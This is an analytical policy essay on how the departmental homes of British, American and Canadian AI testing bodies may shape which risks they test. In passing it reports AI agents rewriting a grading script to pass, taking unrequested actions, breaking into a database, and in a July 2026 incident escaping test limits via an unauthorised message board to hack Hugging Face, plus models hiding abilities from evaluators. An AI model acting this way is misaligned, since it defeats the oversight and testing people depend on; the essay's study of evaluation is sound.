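# How the institutional home of government model testing shapes what gets tested

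## Who tests AI models for governments, and what they test for

Public bodies test powerful AI models, often before their developers release them, to find out what harm the models could do. The UK opened a testing body in November 2023, the US announced one the same month, and Canada followed a year later. The newest American scheme dates from June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a developer can give federal agencies access to an unreleased model for up to 30 days before its first outside partners get it, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

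Thirty days is a short time to test a model that can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work unattended for hours, so someone has to decide what to look for. A cryptographer would probably test what the model can break into. A measurement scientist might first ask whether anyone could repeat the result. Someone who fears machines acting on their own would give the model a task and watch what it does without intervening.

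Which of these people gets the model depends a good deal on the tester's institutional home, meaning the department or agency that houses, oversees and funds it. It is harder to establish whether the home also affects the choice of tests and who learns the results, because the homes differ in budget, legal powers and surrounding politics, any of which could produce the same pattern.

### What the tester gets

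Pre-release access can simply mean that a developer lets testers use a model before its release. Testers can learn more from a version that the public never gets. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a tester who asks for a working cyberattack may learn only that the model refuses. For that reason, developers often give the US Center (the testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) models with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing these models comes closer to showing the worst case, which is what a criminal could do with the model after getting around the filters.

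The same agreements allow for tests in classified environments, where only people with a security clearance can work. A question about a nerve agent or an unpatched flaw in military software can itself be secret, so a tester can't type it into a company's ordinary system. The UK Institute, formally the AI Security Institute, says it also has a privileged view of how companies develop their models, and it tests models both before and after launch.

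By the spring of 2026, government testing of AI models was no longer unusual. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. In April, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK Institute had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These figures don't show who has done more testing, because NIST counted evaluations and Narayan counted models.

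### Capability, safeguards, behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might give it a program with a known security hole and see whether it finds the hole and writes code to exploit it. A more elaborate variety, the uplift study, measures how much the model helps people: one group of volunteers plans a laboratory procedure with the model, another group plans it with a search engine, and the testers compare the plans. In late November 2026 the US Center asked for public comment on a draft about how to run such studies well, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (The "SI" is "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

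A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold. Testers leave the filters on and ask for the same forbidden recipe as a scene in a novel, then in another language, then in ten harmless-looking pieces. They record how often they get it or how many hours an expert needed. Capability and safeguard results make most sense together, since a weak filter is a fairly small problem if the model can't provide dangerous information. The two kinds of results also lead to different remedies. A company can patch a filter within days, and according to Narayan's answer, the UK Institute suggests fixes to companies as well as assessing their safeguards.

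Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it acts on its own. Most involve agents, which are systems that are given a goal and carry out a long chain of steps on a computer without a person approving each one. For example, an agent told to repair a faulty program might instead rewrite the script that grades the repair, if it has access to it, so that the broken program passes. Such cheating in evaluations is a nuisance for testers, and the US Center's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post on it. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that the UK Institute's testers have caught agents taking actions that nobody had requested.

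Behaviour results are the hardest of these to interpret. One working attack is enough to show that a model can write one, but an agent that behaves well in a hundred runs may still behave badly in the next, or in a setting that the testers didn't think to build.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

People often confuse the three risks behind these tests: misuse, misalignment and loss of control. In misuse, the model does what its user wants and the user wants harm, as when a criminal asks it to plan a break-in at a hospital's computer network and it does. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or use of means that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a hospital technician might ask an agent to compile a routine report, and the agent might break into a locked database to finish the job. The technician may still notice and switch the agent off. Loss of control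 begins when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system, perhaps because it has copied itself to other machines.

An incident from July 2026 shows how the categories can overlap. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, coordinating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The chair of the Commons science committee described the incident in a September letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked what it meant for British safety policy. The incident was misalignment on the definition above, and arguably a short loss of control too, but it wasn't misuse because no criminal was involved.

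Loss of control on a larger scale is a forecast, but officials now make it in public. In late November 2026 the UK Institute's two directors warned the prime minister in a letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. In the passages that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors write that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, and that they remain "highly uncertain" about this.

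The same test can be relevant to more than one risk. Skill at breaking into computers matters for misuse, because a criminal could use it, and for loss of control, because an AI agent could use it to escape the environment its operators confine it to. The UK Institute lists "autonomy" as a research area, which covers whether models can copy themselves, do AI research unaided or evade attempts to control them. These are questions about capability, asked in order to assess the risk of losing control. So a body that tests only cyber skills still learns something about whether a model could escape, but very little about whether it would.

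### The kinds of home

NIST is a standards body that specializes in measurement and works with industry on standards that companies adopt voluntarily. The US Center has been part of NIST from the start, under three names. NIST (2025) announced the first name change, from US AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and kept the Center inside the agency.

Governments also commonly place their testing institutes in science and industry ministries. The Canadian Institute belongs to the federal innovation department. Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024) that the minister who launched it hoped trust in AI would encourage people to adopt the technology and so raise productivity. The UK Institute spent most of its existence in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

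Cyber agencies defend networks and collect reports of attacks. Britain's is the National Cyber Security Centre, and Burnham told the MPs that it had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so the distinction between a cyber agency and an intelligence agency is small in practice. The clearest case of an intelligence agency with a formal role in model testing is the US National Security Agency (NSA). Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The trade publication Breaking Defense (2026) described the agency's role in the new scheme as central. US model testing therefore has two institutional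 homes, with the US Center leading unclassified evaluations and the NSA controlling the classified cyber benchmark.

A defence laboratory, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, would give a testing body secure rooms and weapons scientists with security clearances. None of the three countries has put its main testing body in a defence laboratory.

The remaining option is the office of the head of government, and both the British and the American testers have been moving towards it. In July 2026 the UK government broke up the science department and announced that responsibility for the UK Institute would pass to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move seems to have gone through, since the Cabinet Office announced the Institute's new vice-chair in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed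 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), although the Institute's website still carried the old department's name at the end of November. In the US, two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the US Center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press story run by ABC News, 2026).

The British move makes it harder to compare institutional homes. The UK Institute did most of its work inside a science ministry, and its few months under the Cabinet Office give little basis for judging the new arrangement.

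### Three countries in December 2026

| | UK Institute | US Center | Canadian Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Parent | Cabinet Office, after a transfer announced in July 2026; previously the science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
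| Origin and earlier names | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; renamed February 2025 | Announced November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; present name since autumn 2026 | November 2024; no change of name |
| Legal footing | Research body without regulatory powers; no statutory right to a model | Voluntary agreements with developers | Programme of the innovation department |
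| Security partners | Staff and advisers from the national security community, including a former interim director from GCHQ | Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security; the intelligence agencies | Five Eyes channels planned for sensitive reports shared with the UK |
| Confirmed pre-release access | Yes, with a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 | Yes, from five developers | Unconfirmed |

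The five developers in the American column are Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The count comes from The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

The last Canadian entry needs some explanation. When the Canadian Institute opened, a senior official told Hemmadi that Ottawa had not yet decided which risks to check for, or whether to seek models before release at all. Two years on, public descriptions still leave the matter open. The Canadian AI Safety Institute presents its work as research, guidance and joint testing with foreign counterparts. An entry from July 2026 in a policy database, the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), lists technical evaluation of advanced models among its core activities. Neither mentions a developer handing over an unreleased system. In October 2026 Britain and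 Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to no more than "exploring" coordinated evaluations. It's possible that Canada has early access and keeps quiet about it. On the public evidence, though, nobody should count it as a pre-release tester. (The Five Eyes in the table are the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.)

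### Access by consent

Neither the UK Institute nor the US Center can order a company to hand over a model. Britain lacks this power partly because Parliament has not passed a law to grant it. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the missing power among ten gaps in the country's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A new law might not be enough because, as the committee noted, most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction. The US has the jurisdiction but has so far declined to use it this way. A clause in the executive order rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing, and the bills that would require tests before release remain proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

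Companies that agree to government testing get expert help and, sometimes, advance notice of a hole in their safeguards. They also have reasons to limit what they agree to. Hemmadi reported that leading developers pressed the national institutes to work together so that the companies wouldn't have to submit to every one of them. In the same article, Melika Carroll of the Toronto AI firm Cohere argued that testing takes a start-up's time and money, so start-ups are more likely to take part if the tests cover what their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. A tester that needs volunteers has some incentive to take such preferences into account, whichever department it belongs to.

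Testers that rely on developers' consent can also be refused access. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, eight developers agreed to let the UK Institute check their models before launch. Computer Weekly wrote that by the following year a committee of MPs was worried by reports that the institute couldn't get access to some of the models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes a senior US official, whose justification began with "they're American companies". Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for its return, told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed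 about the permanence of any outcome".

Even when testers get access to a model, they get it under conditions. The executive order, as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and nondisclosure. Testers also can't stop a release if they find something alarming. The Commons committee observed that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

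The need for developer access makes it harder to judge how a government body's institutional home affects what it tests. A test of hacking skill needs the model and a target, but a serious test of behaviour may need more from the developer, such as records of the agent's reasoning or a copy of the tools it uses inside the company. If a government body has never run such a test, its parent department may have had other priorities, or the developer may not have offered the access, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

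## Why an agency's mission might decide what it tests

Most of the theory on this subject comes from people who studied American agencies long before governments tested AI models. In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency develops a culture around its critical tasks, the work its front-line staff do every day. Staff come to see that work as the real job and often resist anything that doesn't fit it. A policy consultant who blogs as davekasten retells one of Wilson's cases in a review of the book. Employees of the US Social Security Administration cheered when their hours were extended to evenings and weekends, because they could help more pensioners. But morale collapsed once they also had to judge who was disabled enough to receive a benefit.

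Wilson's workplace safety inspectors are a closer match for AI testers. They preferred to cite clear safety violations, even minor ones, such as a missing guard rail. They gave less attention to health hazards such as bad air, which mattered more but were hard to measure. In AI testing, a working cyberattack is clear evidence, much like a missing guard rail, while an agent's tendency to cheat when nobody is watching is harder to measure.

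Wilson's book is a good source of guesses about the UK and Canadian Institutes, but a poor basis for confident predictions about them. He drew mostly on American cases, and Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* notes that he gave foreign comparisons a single chapter, which used Britain to show how much similar systems can differ. He also had "grave doubts" that anything worth calling organization theory would ever exist.

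### Goals that are hard to measure

In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) treats Congress as a "principal", a party that delegates work, and the agency as its agent. Congress can't watch everything the agency does, so it rewards what it can see. How much effort a goal gets then depends on whether work on it helps or hinders the agency's other goals, and on how accurately outsiders can measure progress. Biber concludes that agencies will do too much on goals that are easy to measure and too little on goals that are hard to measure and compete with the agency's other goals. This can happen even when officials share all of Congress's aims, because Congress can't be sure that they do and so has to reward measured results.

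An agency could solve this problem by developing better measures, but Biber explains why many don't. Government pays less than private employers, so agencies attract people with a sense of mission and hire from the profession that suits it. Those people have little reason to develop measures for goals outside that mission, and old habits persist when Congress adds a new duty. His main example is the US Forest Service, which went on favouring timber after Congress told it to look after wildlife too. Biber concedes that congressional committees and President Reagan were also pushing for more timber, which could also explain what the agency did.

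Misalignment is hard to measure wherever the tester works, and testing for it takes time away from work on cyberattacks. The theory therefore implies that difficulty of measurement alone would lead every testing body to neglect misalignment, the UK Institute as much as the NSA. Institutions would differ only if some made misalignment a main goal while others treated it as an extra.

Research gives reasons both for and against giving each risk its own agency. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US federal agencies that ran more programmes performed worse, largely because they had to take conflicting stances towards the same people. But *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), which presents a formal model, shows that one agency with competing missions can do better than two separate ones if the underlying tasks need coordination, as cyber and control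 tests probably do. The law professor Yoon Ho Alex Lee (2019) adds that an agency that puts one core mission first will pay selective attention to its problems.

Officials also have reputations to protect. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* traces the influence of the US Food and Drug Administration to an image of competence and vigilance, which officials cultivated for a century and which also limited what they could do. The UK Institute and the US Center can't compel anyone, so they depend on their reputations even more. A measurement body would suffer badly if it announced a misalignment finding that nobody could reproduce, while an intelligence agency probably has more to fear from missing a cyberattack.

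Writers on AI institutes have made little use of these ideas. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) mainly describe the British, American and Japanese institutes, which are technical government bodies that focus on safety and have no regulatory powers. They also report a criticism that relates to Lee's argument, that the institutes specialise too much. Davekasten extends Wilson's argument, suggesting that preparing for superintelligent programs may be a job for new agencies because existing ones would resist it.

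### Five routes from home to test

If a parent department does influence testing, it probably does so through the agency's legal mission, its staff, the threat information they hold, the clients they serve and what their superiors count as success.

An agency's mission affects what its staff can justify spending time on. When ministers set up the UK Institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the mission of minimising surprise, and quoted the codebreaker I. J. Good on why science fiction should sometimes be taken seriously. A researcher who wanted to test whether a model would evade its operators could cite that document. An NSA researcher with the same idea would have to explain how it relates to the agency's cyber threshold. But ministers can easily change a mission that isn't set in statute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the UK Institute's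 mandate within 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security.

Staff tend to look for what their training taught them to see. An intelligence agency needs people who can get a security clearance, which rules out most foreign researchers, and it already employs plenty of cryptographers. The professions an agency employs can have a large effect on its work. In his study of the US Federal Trade Commission, Robert Katzmann found that lawyers and economists there favoured different antitrust cases, which he attributed partly to their career prospects. Robert Pitofsky, who was a commissioner there, reviewed the study in *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy*. He doubted the career explanation, since many economists left for consulting firms that valued litigation experience, but he agreed that the economists' growing influence had changed which cases the agency brought.

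Testers can build more realistic tests if they know which hospital systems criminals are attacking, and how, because they can copy the setting and see whether a model makes the attack easier. This favours tests for misuse, since intelligence agencies mostly collect information about people and states. The nearest equivalent for misalignment is developers' records of what AI agents have done wrong inside their companies. Housing model testing in an intelligence agency might eventually narrow the gap. The NSA wants access to far more than a few selected systems, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

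Clients such as companies and government buyers need scores they can compare, and NIST has long supplied them. In July 2026 it unveiled a platform for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the US Center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine the risk of models in chemistry. The AI Security Institute names governments as the audience for its research, which leaves more room for findings that can't be expressed as a score.

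Developers can be clients too. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it has provided services to. The UK Institute comes close to this when it assesses a company's safeguards and also suggests fixes, although the free advice may be part of why companies give it access.

What superiors count as success may also shape what an agency tests. A minister can more easily announce that testers found 30 security holes and companies closed them than that testers looked for deception and aren't sure whether they found it. Pitofsky thought the Federal Trade Commission of the 1950s and early 1960s stuck to manageable cases partly because they brought visible and fairly prompt results, and partly because commissioners believed Congress wanted them. Testers may not feel such pressure directly. The Regulatory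 Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) recalls Wilson's distinction between front-line operators, executives who defend the agency's turf and budget, and managers who absorb the pressure between them. A good manager can protect an unfashionable line of research for years. The US Center had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News, and because it reports informally to the White House, its formal place inside NIST may be a poor guide to whose idea of success counts.

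### Other explanations for the same tests

Elected leaders can redirect a testing body without moving it. The UK Institute sat in the same science ministry through both shifts of its mandate, so its location in government can't explain them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, finds that the British and American name changes had independent causes but moved in the same direction, away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public concern. The Federal Trade Commission's priorities also changed while it kept its place in government. Pitofsky cites a survey in which 89% of the agency's 614 competition cases from 1960 to 1964 rested on a single law against price discrimination. By the late 1970s the share was about 6%, on a slightly different count, and the agency had new leaders, new staff and a much larger budget.

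The effects of funding could also be mistaken for those of mission. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the UK Institute's funding at £100 million until 2030, and the American body's at $10 million for 2024/25, with around a dozen staff. A dozen people can't develop new tests for every risk, so they would sensibly start with tests that already exist. An observer might attribute that choice to NIST's culture rather than its budget.

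The terms on which developers grant access affect testing agencies wherever they sit in government. If companies share a model more readily than the records that a serious test of its behaviour may need, all governments will appear to care more about misuse than about how the model behaves.

Events also influence what gets tested. After the July attack on Hugging Face, any testing body had reason to examine how agents behave under confinement, whichever minister it answered to.

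Immature testing methods are probably the rival explanation hardest to separate from Biber's theory. Testers with a 30-day deadline will use methods that work, and methods for detecting misalignment are new. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a model may conceal abilities from its evaluators, in which case even compulsory testing wouldn't be enough. But somebody has to develop better methods, and Biber would expect an agency with another main goal to leave that to others. The UK Institute's Inspect platform complicates this because it's open source, so one government's laboratory can soon run a test that another government paid for.

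### When the concern comes before the home

Governments don't assign testing bodies to departments at random. A government that mainly fears cyberattacks may give the job to a cyber agency, which then runs cyber tests. That fear would explain both the choice of agency and the choice of tests, and a science ministry might have been told to run much the same tests. This is reverse causation, and a simple comparison of the NSA with the UK Institute can't rule it out. The UK Institute's founders were already worried about risks they called contentious when they set up a research body to study them.

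Even when a leader's priorities explain why an agency was moved, the move can change what its staff do. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that politicians fight over where agencies sit because structure helps determine what the agencies later decide. They studied the US Department of Homeland Security, which President George W. Bush first opposed and then supported in a much larger form than others had proposed. In their account, Bush moved many agencies into the department partly to advance domestic priorities unrelated to security, and gave them security duties without extra money, so they had to take resources from their older work. Cuéllar describes the resulting strain on the Coast Guard's environmental and safety functions, which a group of legislators had foreseen.

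An agency's culture and structure may also shape each other for years. Besley and Persson model this process in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, and find that two organisations with the same technology and market conditions can settle into different lasting cultures. By the same reasoning, an AI testing agency's culture could stem from chance early hires but look, a decade later, like a result of the ministry it belongs to.

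### What would tell the explanations apart

The clearest test would be a testing body that moved, say from a science ministry to an intelligence agency, while its political leaders, budget and access to models stayed the same. If the institutional home matters, the first change should come from new threat information, with tests modelled on real attacks appearing within months of the staff getting clearances. Changes due to new clients and targets might take a budget cycle, and those due to hiring would take longest. At the Federal Trade Commission, where turnover was exceptionally fast, 150 of the 170 lawyers in the competition bureau in 1975 had arrived since 1970. If testing still hadn't changed five years after the move, that would therefore be strong evidence that the home doesn't matter, whereas six months would be too soon to tell.

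If a testing body changed what it tests in the same week it moved to a new institutional home, that would suggest its superiors ordered the change, unless it received a new written mission at the same time.

| Explanation | What should change the tests | How soon | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional home | A move to another department | Months for threat information, years for staff | No change long after a move |
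| Elected leaders' priorities | A new leader or a new instruction | Weeks to months | A lasting shift after a move under the same leaders |
| Budget | More or less money | The next hiring round | Equally rich bodies with different tests |
| Developers' consent | New terms of access | The next model | Bodies with the same access but different tests |
| Recent incidents | A serious failure or attack | Months, in several countries at once | Only one body reacts |
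| Maturity of tests | A new method that others can use | As soon as staff learn it | Some bodies ignore a method that works |

Checking for reverse causation means looking at what the body tested before it moved. If it was already dropping misalignment work in favour of cyber tests, the new home may have followed the change rather than caused it. Moves made for reasons unrelated to testing are the most informative. The UK Institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office partly fits, since the government was breaking up the whole science department. But ministers still chose the destination, and the transfer came in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. If the Institute now does more work on loss of control, the move could have caused that change, or it could have followed a change in priorities.

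### An invented example with 120 tester-days

A testing team's institutional home can matter a great deal even if no one forbids a test. For example, a team might have 120 tester-days for one model, which contains a particular misalignment flaw. Each day spent looking for the flaw has a 2% chance of finding it, regardless of what happened on the other days. The chance of missing it on all *n* days is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

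The team has no chance of finding the flaw if it spends no days testing for misalignment, about an 18% chance if it spends ten days, and about a 55% chance if it spends 40. A manager who cuts the work from 40 days to ten can still truthfully tell Parliament that the team tests for misalignment, but the team will probably miss the flaw.

The first few days spent looking for a flaw are also the most valuable. Suppose a model has a cyber flaw and a misalignment flaw that are equally easy to find. A team that spends all 120 days on cyber testing has about a 91% chance of finding the cyber flaw and no chance of finding the other. Moving ten days to misalignment testing lowers the first chance to 89% and raises the second to 18%. A superior who rewards only cyber findings would notice only the loss, even though the trade looks good overall.

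The 2% is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. The days of a real search are also not independent, because a team that starts with the wrong method may keep using it. Suppose there is an even chance that the team's method finds the flaw at 4% a day and an even chance that it can never find it. The chance of finding the flaw on the first day is still 2%, but the chance of finding it within 40 days is only about 40%, and it never exceeds 50% however long the search lasts. Real testers would also need time to build the test environment, and they would face false alarms, flaws of unequal severity and perhaps a model that behaves better when it detects a test. If the developer withholds the necessary access, no department can find the flaw.

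The example also holds the budget constant. If a team spends a tenth of its time on misalignment, cutting its budget from 400 days to 120 reduces that work from 40 days to 12 and lowers the chance of finding the flaw from 55% to about 22%.

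## What the mandates and agreements say must be tested

A manager allocating 120 tester-days will probably start from what the politicians who oversee the testing body told it to do. Most of those instructions are public, so they are the easiest place to look for the influence of an institutional home. If that home influences testing through an agency's legal mission, a science ministry's testers, a standards institute and an intelligence agency should have different lists of risks. Their lists do differ, but the British and American ones also changed while the testers stayed in the same institutions.

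### Britain's two lists

Ministers gave the UK Institute a wide remit in November 2023. In a joint statement quoted in Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the prime minister's office and the science department promised that it would look into "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. The UK government's founding paper for the institute lists four areas for early tests: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control.

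For dual-use capabilities, the Institute would measure how much a model helps people who want to do harm, for example with hacking, chemistry, biology or disinformation. For societal impacts, it would look at biased answers, discrimination, threats to privacy and psychological harm. For system safety and security, it would test safeguards. For loss of control, it would look at whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

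The paper's wording on loss of control is slightly inconsistent. A summary refers to "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to it, which covers both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. The fuller description mentions only abilities. A researcher who wanted to study a model's inclinations and a manager who thought capability tests were enough could therefore both cite the paper in support.

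Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and run a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office. In the same release, Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that technology experts were unconvinced and worried about a pivot from safety to national security.

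Kyle's claim misdescribed the Institute's instructions on bias, since the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. Ten days after Munich, he told MPs that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and a minister repeated the statement in the Lords (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The statement could still be a fair account of how the staff spent their time, if they had never done much work on bias. The claim holds up better on defence, because the founding paper had already promised to draw on defence and national security experts. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Institute under both names, also said that it had focused on security from the start.

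The science department continued to work on bias after removing it from the Institute's remit. Kyle explained that other programmes in the department dealt with it, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. A department's concerns are therefore an unreliable guide to the instructions it gives its testing body.

The Munich press release on the renaming didn't mention loss of control. But in his statement of 24 February, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the view that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He added that the Institute would be critical to dealing with this. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, he repeated the point about the models but not the sentence on the Institute's role (Kyle, 2025). In both texts he presented loss of control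 as a future risk. He named no test for it and set up no team, whereas criminal misuse got a team straight away.

The AI Security Institute's description of its research goes further than anything Kyle wrote. It lists alignment (how reliably systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned) alongside cyber misuse and safeguards. Either the staff interpreted a short ministerial remark broadly or they carried on with work the 2023 paper had authorised.

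Kyle also instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from", whether or not their developers publish them openly. He praised American companies for taking security seriously but did not exempt them.

### Washington's first division of labour

President Biden assigned different risks to different agencies in National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026. It remains useful because it shows how one president, at a single point in time, decided which institution suited each test.

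Biden made the US Center the lead for voluntary unclassified testing. It had 180 days to test at least two models before their release, if the companies cooperated. The Center had to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. Where appropriate, the tests would also address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

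The NSA had 120 days to build up classified testing of how much models could speed up cyberattacks if misused. The Energy Department, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, had to test for nuclear and radiological risks and finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Biden asked the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Center to draw up a joint plan for classified tests on chemical and biological threats.

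Any agency that tested a model had to send the results to the civilian testers within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The civilian testers were responsible for telling developers about dangerous findings. They had no role in judging AI that the security agencies wanted for their own use.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US Center and shortened its list of risks to test. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center's unclassified evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list no longer mentioned autonomy or discrimination. "Such as" leaves it open, but the word "demonstrable" matters more. Biber predicted that agencies would neglect goals that are hard to measure, and here the instruction itself favours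 risks that testers can readily show.

Lutnick also told the Center to assess foreign systems, particularly those of adversaries, and to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden instruction that changes what a model does when it receives a particular cue. If a Chinese developer plants one on purpose, the model is doing what its developer intended, so the risk is closer to sabotage than to misalignment. Lutnick didn't ask the Center to look for hidden misbehaviour in American models, although the methods would overlap a good deal. Kyle had told the British testers to examine models from everywhere, so on paper a British tester had a clearer instruction to scrutinise an American model than an American tester did.

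The US Center stayed inside NIST throughout, but its list of what to test included autonomy and discrimination under Biden but neither under Trump. This is evidence against the idea that the institutional home alone determines what gets tested. Both sets of instructions applied for about a year, because Trump left Biden's memorandum in force until June 2026. Staff probably followed the newer set, which came from their own secretary.

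When NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement lists no risks beyond a general reference to national security. It does open the work to evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. Specialists from other departments can therefore take part in tests that NIST leads, which makes it harder to attribute those tests to NIST's own culture.

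### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

A month after those agreements, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order that brought the NSA into pre-release testing. The relevant part, section 3, takes up less than a page in the Federal Register.

The opening sentence of section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA on behalf of the defense department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on behalf of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the scheme. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the director of NIST. NIST, the US Center's parent agency, therefore only advises on a benchmark that others build. The Congressional Research Service describes an even smaller role for NIST. Its list of tasks includes NIST under the framework for access to models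 but not under the benchmark, although the section's opening sentence covers both.

Clause (a), on the benchmark, requires the three bodies to develop a classified process for assessing "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the threshold for covered frontier models. It does not mention biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, autonomy or deception. The clause gives the decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the defense department. That list includes neither NIST nor the Treasury, although the Treasury is named first among the bodies that must build the benchmark.

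The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean either setting the threshold or judging whether a particular model exceeds it. The director makes the final decision on at least one of these, and most commentators assume it is the judgement on each model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label".

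A threshold based on cyber skill alone can miss a dangerous model. A small model trained on biological data might give expert help with a pathogen but be very poor at hacking. A customer-service agent might routinely hide its mistakes from the people who use it. Neither would count as a covered frontier model. The threshold probably misses fewer of the largest general models, because those that are very good at chemistry or at acting alone also tend to be good at finding software flaws.

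Clause (b) requires the same bodies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model meets the definition, give the government 30 days of early access, and help choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The clause on access doesn't list any tests, so an agency could spend some of the 30 days checking whether a covered model deceives its operators, if the developer agreed. But the same clause allows restrictions on how the government uses the model, which a developer could use to limit the testing to cybersecurity.

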